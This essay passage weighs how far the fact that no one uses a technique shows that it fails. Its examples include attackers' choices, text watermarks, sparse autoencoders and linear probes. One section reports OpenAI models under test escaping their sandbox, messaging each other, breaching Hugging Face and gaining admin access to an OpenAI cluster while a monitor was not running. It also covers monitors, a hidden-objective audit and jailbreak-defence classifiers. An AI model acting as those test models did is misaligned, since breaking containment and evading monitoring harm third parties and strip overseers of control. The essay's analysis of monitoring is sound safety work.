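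Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether a powerful forerunner would earn money. Yudkowsky thinks regulation can prevent that, so a company might build an AI capable of ending the world while its self-driving car was still waiting for approval. If he is right, the lack of a profitable forerunner is weak evidence of safety. But the same point weakens the example of the drug companies, which may have had less to gain than the blog post assumed. Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold and its much better successor had not yet changed much in the real world, because designing a vaccine takes a day and getting permission to sell it takes years. Christiano guessed that the successor's value was fairly small.

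Christiano's investments were a small test of how quickly competition removes an advantage. He thought Nvidia charged about ten times what its AI chips cost to make and expected rivals to reduce this markup, so he had moved most of his Nvidia money into other chip companies. By the time of the debate, those shares had risen 50 percent in a year, while Nvidia's had risen 70 percent, and he admitted that he had been wrong to expect Google to compete harder. One year of share prices is weak evidence, but competitors were slow to take an opportunity that everyone could see.

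Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet that would settle the matter but did not find one. Christiano predicted that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, would be worth less than $10 million a year at first and that its value would then double annually. Yudkowsky was willing to bet on "literally anything else", but he expected no particular path.

### The case for an undiscovered approach

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a far more efficient kind of AI has yet to be discovered. He thinks language models lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence" and make up for it with huge amounts of computing and engineering. He guesses that the new approach could train a human-level AI on about one gaming GPU. Once the approach did anything impressive, it might need at most 30 person-years of further work to far surpass people.

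His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, which he regards as more or less one learning method repeated. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome that differs little from a chimpanzee's. Yet the same design has produced farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Researchers have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but none has led to a simulation with much practical use. So there is at least one powerful learning method that nobody has worked out.

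This is a good answer to anyone who says that no such method can exist. It gives much weaker support to his estimates of the computing and work required, which depend on disputed views about what the brain does.

Byrnes also responds to the objection that someone would have found the method already. He concedes that it is rare for a very profitable technology to have a sudden breakthrough that people could have made many years earlier. But he lists a few examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a $1 million prize for a proof. He writes that the lack of a proof shows that the problem is hard, but not that any proof has to be complicated.

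About a year and a half later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's language model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Only a week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

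The proof supports Byrnes's point that a long failure under strong incentives doesn't mean there is nothing to find, but not his hope that the answer will look simple. Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero, though a shorter proof may still exist. The discovery also came from a language model, the kind of AI that Byrnes expects something else to replace.

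A simple model shows how much we can learn from a long search that finds nothing. Suppose 100 research groups have looked for a better approach to AI for ten years. If each group had a 1 percent chance of finding it in any year, the probability that they all missed it is about 1 in 23,000. If each had a 0.01 percent chance, that probability is 90 percent. Now suppose the approach had a 30 percent prior probability of existing and, if it exists, is equally likely to be easy to find (the 1 percent case) or hard (the 0.01 percent case). Ten years of failure lower the probability that it exists from 30 percent to 16 percent, and if it does exist, it is almost certainly hard to find.

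In the hard case, the 100 groups together have only a 1 percent chance of success in the next year, so the overall chance of a discovery that year is about 0.2 percent. The failed search is therefore poor evidence that the approach doesn't exist but good evidence that nobody is about to find it, as long as the amount of searching stays about the same. If AI systems increased it a hundredfold, the chance of a discovery in the next year would be about 10 percent.

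Critics of Byrnes have a better reply than "someone would have found it". Even if the approach exists, its first versions would probably be far less efficient than the brain. People would run them in large data centres, combine them with language models and deploy them as soon as they were useful. Someone should have used far more computing power to train an AI that automated much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming GPU. Evolution gives this view some support, because it proceeds in small steps that mostly have to be useful in themselves, so the brain's method is unlikely to be useless until it is complete.

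Defenders of Byrnes's view answer that people might assemble the parts in a different order. Engineers developed the steam engine through many cruder engines that worked, but someone copying a finished engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until they added the last piece. Defenders also doubt that parts of the brain's method would improve language models, since developers already use its easily borrowed ideas. The critics' reply still seems stronger, because many groups would have a reason to use a half-finished version. But even if the critics are right, people would have perhaps only a year's warning.

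The amount of warning also depends on how new the approach is. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* places the discoveries behind language models in a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 to the transformer in 2017. AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning too. A new approach that branched off from the transformer could use most of today's chips and software, so outsiders might see little sign of it before it caught up.

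### Why attackers pass over a clever method

People also apply the efficiency argument to attacks that researchers have already published. Many of these attacks fool a machine-learning system by using its gradients, which describe how its output responds to small changes in the input. At a research seminar in July 2022, participants from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess" instead. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

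The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems have caused harm, and found none that involved gradients. A security company also gave them data from its detector of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal information. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

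Apruzzese and colleagues' explanation is that attackers choose whatever reaches their goal with the least money and effort. Real systems often combine several layers of defence, some without any machine learning, so fooling one model may achieve nothing. The researchers also studied a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector in as few tries as possible. The winning team needed 320 tries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so fewer tries did not mean less time. Academic papers seldom measure the money or time an attack takes. Among 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, the researchers found 88 on attacking or defending machine learning. Only three of these gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

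*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes a similar view of systems that detect intruders in computer networks. An outsider normally can't see such a system's gradients, and most defences against gradient attacks use a lot of resources for the little protection they add.

Apruzzese and colleagues are cautious about the claim in their own title. They answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their phishing data include only pages that made the detector unsure, so a page that fooled it completely would be missing. The evidence is still good enough to conclude that gradient attacks play at most a small part in ordinary crime, and companies have reasonably put other defences first. But it doesn't show that these attacks fail. They work in laboratory tests, and attackers could turn to them if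 simpler methods stopped working.

### Most openings go unused

Software flaws show on a much larger scale how often attackers ignore something they could use. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1 percent. The security firm VulnCheck (2026) found that people had written code to exploit more than 10,000 of that year's flaws, although much of the AI-generated code did not work. Even if all 422 exploited flaws were among those 10,000, attackers used only about 4 percent of them.

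Newly exploited flaws have been falling as a share of published flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. Attackers did not become less active, since exploited flaws rose by 10 percent over the previous six months while published flaws rose by 45 percent. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, or 1.3 percent.

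If a usable flaw has only a 1.4 percent chance of being visibly used, then seeing no use lowers an initial estimate of 30 percent that the flaw is usable to 29.7 percent. An attacker needs only one way in, so most other flaws will go unused however well they would work.

Non-use is better evidence about which flaws attackers will use soon, so a company that can't fix everything should start with the flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The few flaws that attackers use cause a great deal of harm. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that exploited flaws were the most common way into victims' systems in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, accounting for 31 percent of the breaches.

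Some flaws that look unused are also in use already. In Garrity's data, attackers had exploited 23 percent of the 495 flaws on or before the day each was published. Others become targets months or years later. VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers to see what attackers try, and recorded attacks using 61 of the 495. The American government's public list of exploited flaws included only 12 of those 61, so someone who relied on it alone would have wrongly concluded that nobody was using the other 49.

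### AI in real intrusions

Reports of attackers using AI have increased quickly. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 5 reported cyberattacks involving AI in 2023. The table shows the counts for later years and how many of those attacks AI partly carried out itself instead of only assisting a person.

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | AI did attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
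| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

At the end of 2024, nobody had reported a case of AI being used to carry out an attack. The models available then may have been no use for that, but defenders who relied on the lack of reports to decide what to prepare for would have been wrong within a year.

The database counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from people looking harder for cases. Of the 289 cases since 2023, the database grades 146 as confirmed and 33 as suspected, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. More reporting would explain the growing total more easily than the growing share in the last column, though security firms may prefer to write about the most dramatic cases, which could also raise that share.

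Other counts support this. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports that the security firm CrowdStrike saw AI-enabled attacks nearly double in a year. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) describes a report that linked AI to most attacks that extort money from victims, but a link to AI does not necessarily mean that AI carried out the attack. Firms that sell protection also have a reason to stress the danger.

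*Nowhere, man* (2026), a report from the security firm Sophos, concludes that the excitement about AI "didn’t deliver a sea change for practical defense". THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research from August 2026 similarly found AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the methods defenders already faced.

Attackers adopted AI quickly and neglected gradient attacks, probably for the same reason. AI made familiar work easier, while gradient attacks took extra effort to achieve what simpler tricks already could. Defenders who want to predict what attackers will do next should therefore watch how much effort each method takes, because a method can go unused for years and then spread quickly once it becomes easier.

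### When a precaution is worth its cost

Even strong evidence from non-use leaves some risk. It might, for example, lower the probability that a technique works from 30 percent to 4 percent, and whether 4 percent is small enough to ignore depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p*, it is worth taking when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*

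If the danger would cause a loss of 100 and the precaution a loss of 1, the precaution is worth taking when the probability that the danger is real exceeds 1 percent. At 4 percent, it prevents an expected loss of 4, so it is worth taking even though the danger is probably not real. Doing nothing can therefore be a mistake even when the technique almost certainly doesn't work.

The rule uses the probability of the loss, which can be much lower than the probability that the method works. If there is a 4 percent chance that an attack works and a 10 percent chance that anyone would use it if it did, the probability of a loss is 0.4 percent, and the same precaution is no longer worth taking. If a precaution would stop only half of the losses, the probability of a loss must be twice as high to justify it.

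The main objection is that this rule leads to endless precaution. People can imagine disasters without limit, and if the imagined loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to justify almost any expense. This reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, however unlikely it may be. The opposite mistake is to wait for certainty. When someone told Byrnes that AI's rapid progress was not guaranteed to continue, he agreed but called this "the wrong threshold" for deciding whether to prepare.

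Part of the answer is to count all of a precaution's downsides. It takes money and staff time, may delay useful products or block good research, and can create new dangers. If counting these raises the total from 1 to 5, the threshold becomes 5 percent, and a 4 percent chance of harm no longer justifies the precaution. Budgets are also limited, so a precaution has to be better than other uses of the same money as well as better than doing nothing. By that standard, fixing a randomly chosen software flaw is usually a poor investment. If the chance of exploitation is 1.4 percent, the loss has to be more than 71 times the cost of the repair to justify it. That 1.4 percent is roughly the chance that anyone anywhere is attacked, so the chance for a single company is lower still.

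Researchers can also often find out whether the danger is real. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes how the designers of early nuclear weapons worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They continued the project and analysed the risk until its estimated probability fell below a level they would accept. The post also expresses hope that developers will test new AI systems in simulations before releasing them.

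The most direct check for AI is to test whether a model can do the dangerous thing. In the earlier example, a precaution costs 5 and the chance of a loss of 100 is 4 percent. Without more information, the developer following the rule skips the precaution and accepts an expected loss of 4. With a perfectly reliable test that costs 0.1, the developer can pay for the precaution only when the result is bad. The expected cost is then 0.1 plus 4 percent of 5, or 0.3.

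Real tests can miss a capability. If a test detects a capability 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability that the model has it from 4 percent to about 0.8 percent. That is just below the threshold for the original precaution. Such a test is more informative than non-use because the testers know that someone tried, how hard they tried and what happened. But it has to be repeated for each new model, since a capability that one model lacks may appear in the next.

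## Safety techniques that developers do not use

Cutters in Sialkot resisted a better die because they would do the extra work while the owner kept the savings. A developer deciding whether to add a safety technique is often in the same position. The developer pays for the engineering and computing and may lose customers, while much of the benefit goes to people who have no dealings with the developer.

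Suppose a technique costs a developer 3 and prevents harm worth 10, of which the developer would have borne only 2. The developer will reject the technique, although using it would leave everyone together better off by 7. The developer would also reject a technique that did nothing, so an outsider can't tell from the rejection whether the technique works. The rejection is informative only if the developer would bear more than 30 percent of the harm.

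An outsider seldom knows that share. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a developer would gain from a working safety technique, and that each of the other three links between working and visible use holds with 80 percent probability. Seeing no use then lowers the probability that the technique works from 30 percent to 28 percent. If all four links held with 80 percent probability, it would fall to 21 percent. Companies may also adopt safety measures for show. If a useless technique had a 15 percent chance of visible use, instead of the usual 5 percent, non-use in the first case would be almost no evidence that the technique fails.

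Some safety techniques do benefit developers commercially. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly out of safety research. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Developers quickly adopted the method. If they had ignored such a commercially valuable technique, it would have been reasonable to suspect a flaw.

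### OpenAI's text watermark

A watermark for AI text is a hidden pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number determines which one the model picks. With a watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words.

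The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a version of this in 2022, when he was working at OpenAI. The key gives each candidate word *i* a number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. If the model gives that word probability *p*ᵢ, it picks the word with the largest value of

*r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ)

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the watermark key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. Raising each number to the power of one over the word's probability gives 0.31 and 0.41, so the model writes "grey", which has the higher value. The key's numbers change with the preceding words, and over many sentences the model still chooses each word in proportion to its probability. A watermark therefore need not make the writing worse.

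Someone who has the key can work out the number for every word in a text. In ordinary writing these numbers average 0.5. When a watermarked model chooses between two equally likely words, it takes the one with the higher number, which raises the average to 0.67. After 25 such choices the average is about three standard deviations above 0.5, and after 200 it is about eight. But when only one word is possible, the model has to use it whatever its number, so the average for those words stays at 0.5. The watermark is therefore hard to detect in short passages, mathematics and plain facts.

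The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had not released a text watermark that had been ready for about a year (*There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT. OpenAI Hasn't Released It*). According to internal documents, its detection rate was 99.9 percent when ChatGPT had written enough of the text.

The documents also described two surveys from April 2023, and the programmer Willison (2024) quotes the article's account of them. People worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. But 69 percent of ChatGPT's own users expected such a tool to cause false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but a company would worry even if only a third of those users did. Willison concluded that a watermark would put the company at a disadvantage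 and achieve little, since a determined cheat could use another company's model.

OpenAI gave its reasons that same day in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The method was highly accurate, even after local changes such as paraphrasing. It did worse when someone translated the text or had another AI model reword it, so it was trivial for bad actors to get round. The company also worried about stigmatising non-native speakers who use AI as a writing aid. Even a low rate of false alarms would produce many of them across a large volume of text. OpenAI said it had put images and audio first because they carried greater risks.

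Only the point about rewording concerns whether a watermark can detect AI text. The others concern how detection would affect users, and all except the false alarms would apply even to a perfect detector. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered compared with the fear of losing customers. Google was a counterexample, having begun to watermark text from its Gemini models in 2024. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers and found no significant difference.

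### What changed when the law applied to everyone

The European Union's AI Act now requires companies to mark generated text in a machine-readable form. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a code of practice on how to comply. The European Commission (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft among them.

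Anthropic announced its watermark on 14 August and said it would apply it worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to one region. OpenAI followed on 5 October, announcing in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that eligible EU users of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex would get watermarked text within weeks. For customers who build on OpenAI's models, the watermark would be off by default, but they could switch it on anywhere. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), only approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector.

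The nearly 30 percent in the survey had objected to a watermark when a rival had none. A law that also binds rivals removes most of that objection, and companies that had held back for years complied within months. Outside the EU, where no such law applies, OpenAI still leaves the watermark off by default, though it gives a different reason, that it wants room to learn from real use. The quick compliance under the law and the default outside the EU suggest that cost and competition had held the watermark back more than doubt about whether it could work.

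OpenAI's published results are more mixed than the 99.9 percent figure. When set to raise false alarms on about 1 percent of unmarked text, the detector detected the watermark in about 80 percent of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95 percent of those twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

Editing does far more damage. The last column below shows OpenAI's figures, reported by the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입*, for 400-token texts in which someone has swapped some of the words for synonyms. One reason for the steep fall is that if each word's number depends on the four words before it, replacing one word also spoils the numbers of the next four. The middle column shows this effect as the share of five-word runs that random swaps would leave intact. The four-word assumption is illustrative and not a detail of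 OpenAI's design.

| Words swapped | Five-word runs left intact | Texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% |
| 10% | 59% | 66% |
| 25% | 24% | 17% |

OpenAI was right in 2024 that a determined person could defeat a watermark. It may have overstated how well its watermark withstood paraphrasing, unless its earlier method was more robust than the one it released.

How much a 17 percent detection rate matters depends on what the detector is used for. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 2,000. If nobody edits the text and the detector catches 95 percent of the ChatGPT essays, it correctly flags 1,900 and wrongly flags 80 of the other 8,000, so about 4 percent of the accused students are innocent. If every student who used ChatGPT replaces a quarter of the words, the detector correctly flags only 340 essays and still wrongly flags 80, so 19 percent of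 the accused are innocent. A watermark is therefore poor evidence against an individual student, though it is a reasonable way to estimate how much unedited AI text is in circulation.

Some of the benefit also depends on what other companies do. A study for the European Commission (2026) assessed marking techniques on five requirements, including whether a single detector could work across providers. Anthropic's key can't detect text from another company's model. A teacher would therefore need access to every company's detector, which no developer can supply alone.

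The new adoption is also only weak evidence that watermarking works. A company facing a fine will probably install a watermark whether or not it is much use. If the chance of visible adoption under the law is 95 percent for a technique that works and 90 percent for one that doesn't, adoption raises a 30 percent prior only to 31 percent. The published detection rates are much better evidence than the companies' compliance.

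### The monitor that was not running

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI used it on many of its largest reinforcement learning runs and most of the internal use of its coding agents, but not on these tests.

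OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the monitoring system OpenAI had deployed by late August would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models first breached Hugging Face on 11 July. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the intrusion came on 19 July, so the monitoring system would have alerted OpenAI more than nine days earlier.

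OpenAI is evaluating its own system, and it is not the system that existed in July. The company improved the monitor's ability to catch this sort of behaviour during its investigation. A detector will do well on incidents that its designers used to adjust it. A fairer test would use incidents they had never seen.

An earlier alert to staff might not have led anyone to stop the tests, either. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool flagged unusual network activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to one of these tests, and the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Another team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in early July did not understand what this meant.

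Fortune (2026) reports that the independent investigators had so much log data that they had to rely on AI models to read it, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, found the models' analysis often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. This doesn't show that the monitor would have failed, since flagging one alarming step is easier than reconstructing weeks of activity, but it does make OpenAI's confidence look a little high.

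OpenAI had a good reason to leave some safeguards out of these tests. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, and safeguards that restrain the models would change the result. For example, the instructions and software around the models in its products can reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But this reason hardly applies to a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm, because it doesn't affect the score unless someone stops the run. The technical report gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that monitoring had historically concentrated on internal coding rather than research.

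OpenAI has since required the monitor for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For models of Astra's class, it also requires the monitor for every other use with tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and it is building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

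The monitor's absence from these tests in July was not evidence that it was ineffective. OpenAI was using it widely, which is mild evidence that the company found it useful, and nobody had tried it on these tests and been disappointed. An outsider would have had trouble drawing any conclusion. They might have assumed that the monitor covered these tests because they knew OpenAI monitored its agents, or, if they heard that it didn't, that there was a technical reason.

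### Sparse autoencoders

In other cases a developer tries a technique, finds it disappointing and publishes the reasons. The best recent example is sparse autoencoders, a technique from interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model.

A single number in a language model's internal state rarely has one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the state *x* as a sum of a few recognisable parts:

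*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is present. There may be millions of features, but the training pushes nearly every *f* to zero, so only a few describe any one state. Researchers then name a feature by looking at which texts activate it. In 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). When they strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost everything it wrote.

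Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tested whether the features were useful for a practical job, detecting harmful intent in users' requests (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*). Some of the requests were of kinds absent from the detectors' training data. The team compared detectors built from an autoencoder's features with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use the raw internal state. The probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar kinds of request, where the feature-based detectors did clearly worse. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed about half the gap. The team decided to make fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

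In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got a similar result on a much wider range of tasks. They used 113 datasets and deliberately made the conditions hard, with little data, wrong labels or a change of subject between training and test. The autoencoders beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

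DeepMind published its methods with its report, and a second group supported the findings. Under the earlier figures for a reported failure, an initial 30 percent chance that sparse autoencoders are the better way to detect a known kind of harm falls to about 5 percent.

But probes are best suited to detecting something known, because training one requires examples of what to look for. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it might find something nobody thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The DeepMind team itself found autoencoder features helpful for spotting flaws in datasets and did not rule out a later breakthrough.

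A more realistic exercise provides some evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to identify the goal. Three succeeded, with sparse autoencoders among their tools. Those three could also search the model's training data, but the fourth could not, so it is hard to say how much the autoencoders contributed.

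Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey writes that the team is moving away from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but is having more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

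A team with an 18-month deadline will drop a project that needs five years, whether or not it would eventually succeed. The change is therefore good evidence that a full explanation of a large model isn't close, but weak evidence about whether one is possible. The difficulty that Lindsey reports, after years of work by one of the strongest groups in the field, should still count as some evidence against that possibility.

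### Linear probes

The technique that beat the autoencoders was older and much simpler. A linear probe multiplies each number in the internal state by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*

A high probe score indicates a harmful request, or whatever else the researchers have trained the probe to recognise. Alain and Bengio described the method in 2016 in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and used it to study how image-recognition networks sort pictures from one layer to the next.

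Probes require almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute its internal state anyway. A probe on a state of 5,000 numbers needs 5,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 30 billion active parameters needs about 30 billion. Using a second language model to read every conversation can easily take a million times more computation than using a probe.

Nearly a decade passed before developers described probes as part of the protection on their main products. In January 2026 Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings had informed the use of probes against misuse in Gemini. The same month Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a defence against attempts to get a model to break its rules. It combines probes with other classifiers and sends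 only suspicious conversations to the classifiers that need more computing. The system needed a fortieth of the computing of the version used for comparison, and it refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

In 2022, it would have been mostly wrong to conclude that probes didn't work for safety because nobody was using them, though the conclusion would have sounded fair. Developers had less to guard against then, since their models could give little help with a serious cyberattack. Probes became worth engineers' time when the models became more dangerous and checking every conversation with another large model became expensive.

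The sceptic would have been partly right, though. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes failed when moved from short inputs to long ones, and the team had to design new kinds and train them on more varied data. The 2016 version would have done badly in a product. A variant of the idea reached users instead, as with looped transformers.

### Do developers know best?

A defender of the efficiency argument can reply that developers have plenty of reason to care about safety, because a model that misbehaves may damage their own systems, drive away customers and bring in regulators. Developers also know far more about their models than outsiders do, so if they don't use a safety technique, they have presumably decided that it isn't worth using.

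The Hugging Face incident had real consequences for the developer, OpenAI. The models also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, moved staff to security and alignment, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It describes the cost and delay as significant. OpenAI already had a monitor that it had not switched on, and it surely would have done so if it had foreseen all this.

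The weakness of the reply is that OpenAI didn't foresee the accident. A company can have a reason to prevent an accident without knowing where it will happen. Before July, extending the monitor was certain to take work, and the loss it might prevent looked too remote to justify that work. After July, the work seemed justified because OpenAI had raised its estimate of the danger. The monitor itself had not become much more effective, apart from the adjustments made in hindsight.

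The reply also works better for some harms than for others. If a model deletes customers' files, they quickly complain and take their business elsewhere, so the developer has both the motive and the information to find a remedy. If the developer still doesn't use a cheap remedy, that is good evidence that the remedy fails. When ChatGPT writes a student's essay, the school bears the harm and the student is satisfied, so OpenAI has less reason to find a remedy. In the most extreme accidents, a developer can lose no more than the value of the company, however much everyone else loses.

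Developers' superior knowledge is most useful as evidence when they publish it. Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders shows which task the team tried and how far the method fell short. Outsiders could use OpenAI's 2024 statement to separate its doubts about robustness, which later figures confirmed, from its doubts about fairness.

### When a trial is worth running

Suppose an outsider has taken non-use into account and gives a safety technique a 24 percent chance of working. That is where a 30 percent prior ends up if a working technique would have had a 30 percent chance of visible use. If the technique works, it is worth 50 after the cost of installing it, and a trial to find out costs 2. The expected benefit of a reliable trial is

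0.24 × 50 − 2 = 10

So the trial is well worth running, even though the technique probably doesn't work. It would break even if the technique had a 2/50, or 4 percent, chance of working. In the earlier table, non-use lowered a 30 percent prior that far only when a working technique had a 90 percent chance of being visibly used.

Real trials are sometimes wrong. If a working technique passes this one only 80 percent of the time, the expected benefit falls to 7.6. If one useless technique in ten also passes, and installing a useless technique wastes 5, the benefit falls by another 0.4. The trial is still worth running. The figure of 50 may need a larger correction, because people who propose a technique tend to overestimate its value. At a value of 8, the trial would no longer be worth running.

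A trial also has to be a better use of effort than the others that the same people could run. Some trials take little work, such as running a new monitor on the records of old incidents, as OpenAI did after July. The hardest part is finding incidents that the designers haven't already used to improve the monitor. Another large test of sparse autoencoders on known harms would be a poor choice after two negative results. A test of whether they reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for would take more work to design, but the result is much less certain, so there is more to learn.

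The calculation changes again when the developer counts only its own share of the benefit. If it would keep only a tenth, it expects to gain 1.2 from a trial that costs 2, so it has good reason not to run the trial. It needs to keep more than a sixth for the trial to be worthwhile. Below that share, a trial whose expected net benefit to the world is five times its cost will happen only if somebody else pays for it or a regulator requires it. Even then, the developer may have to provide access to its models.
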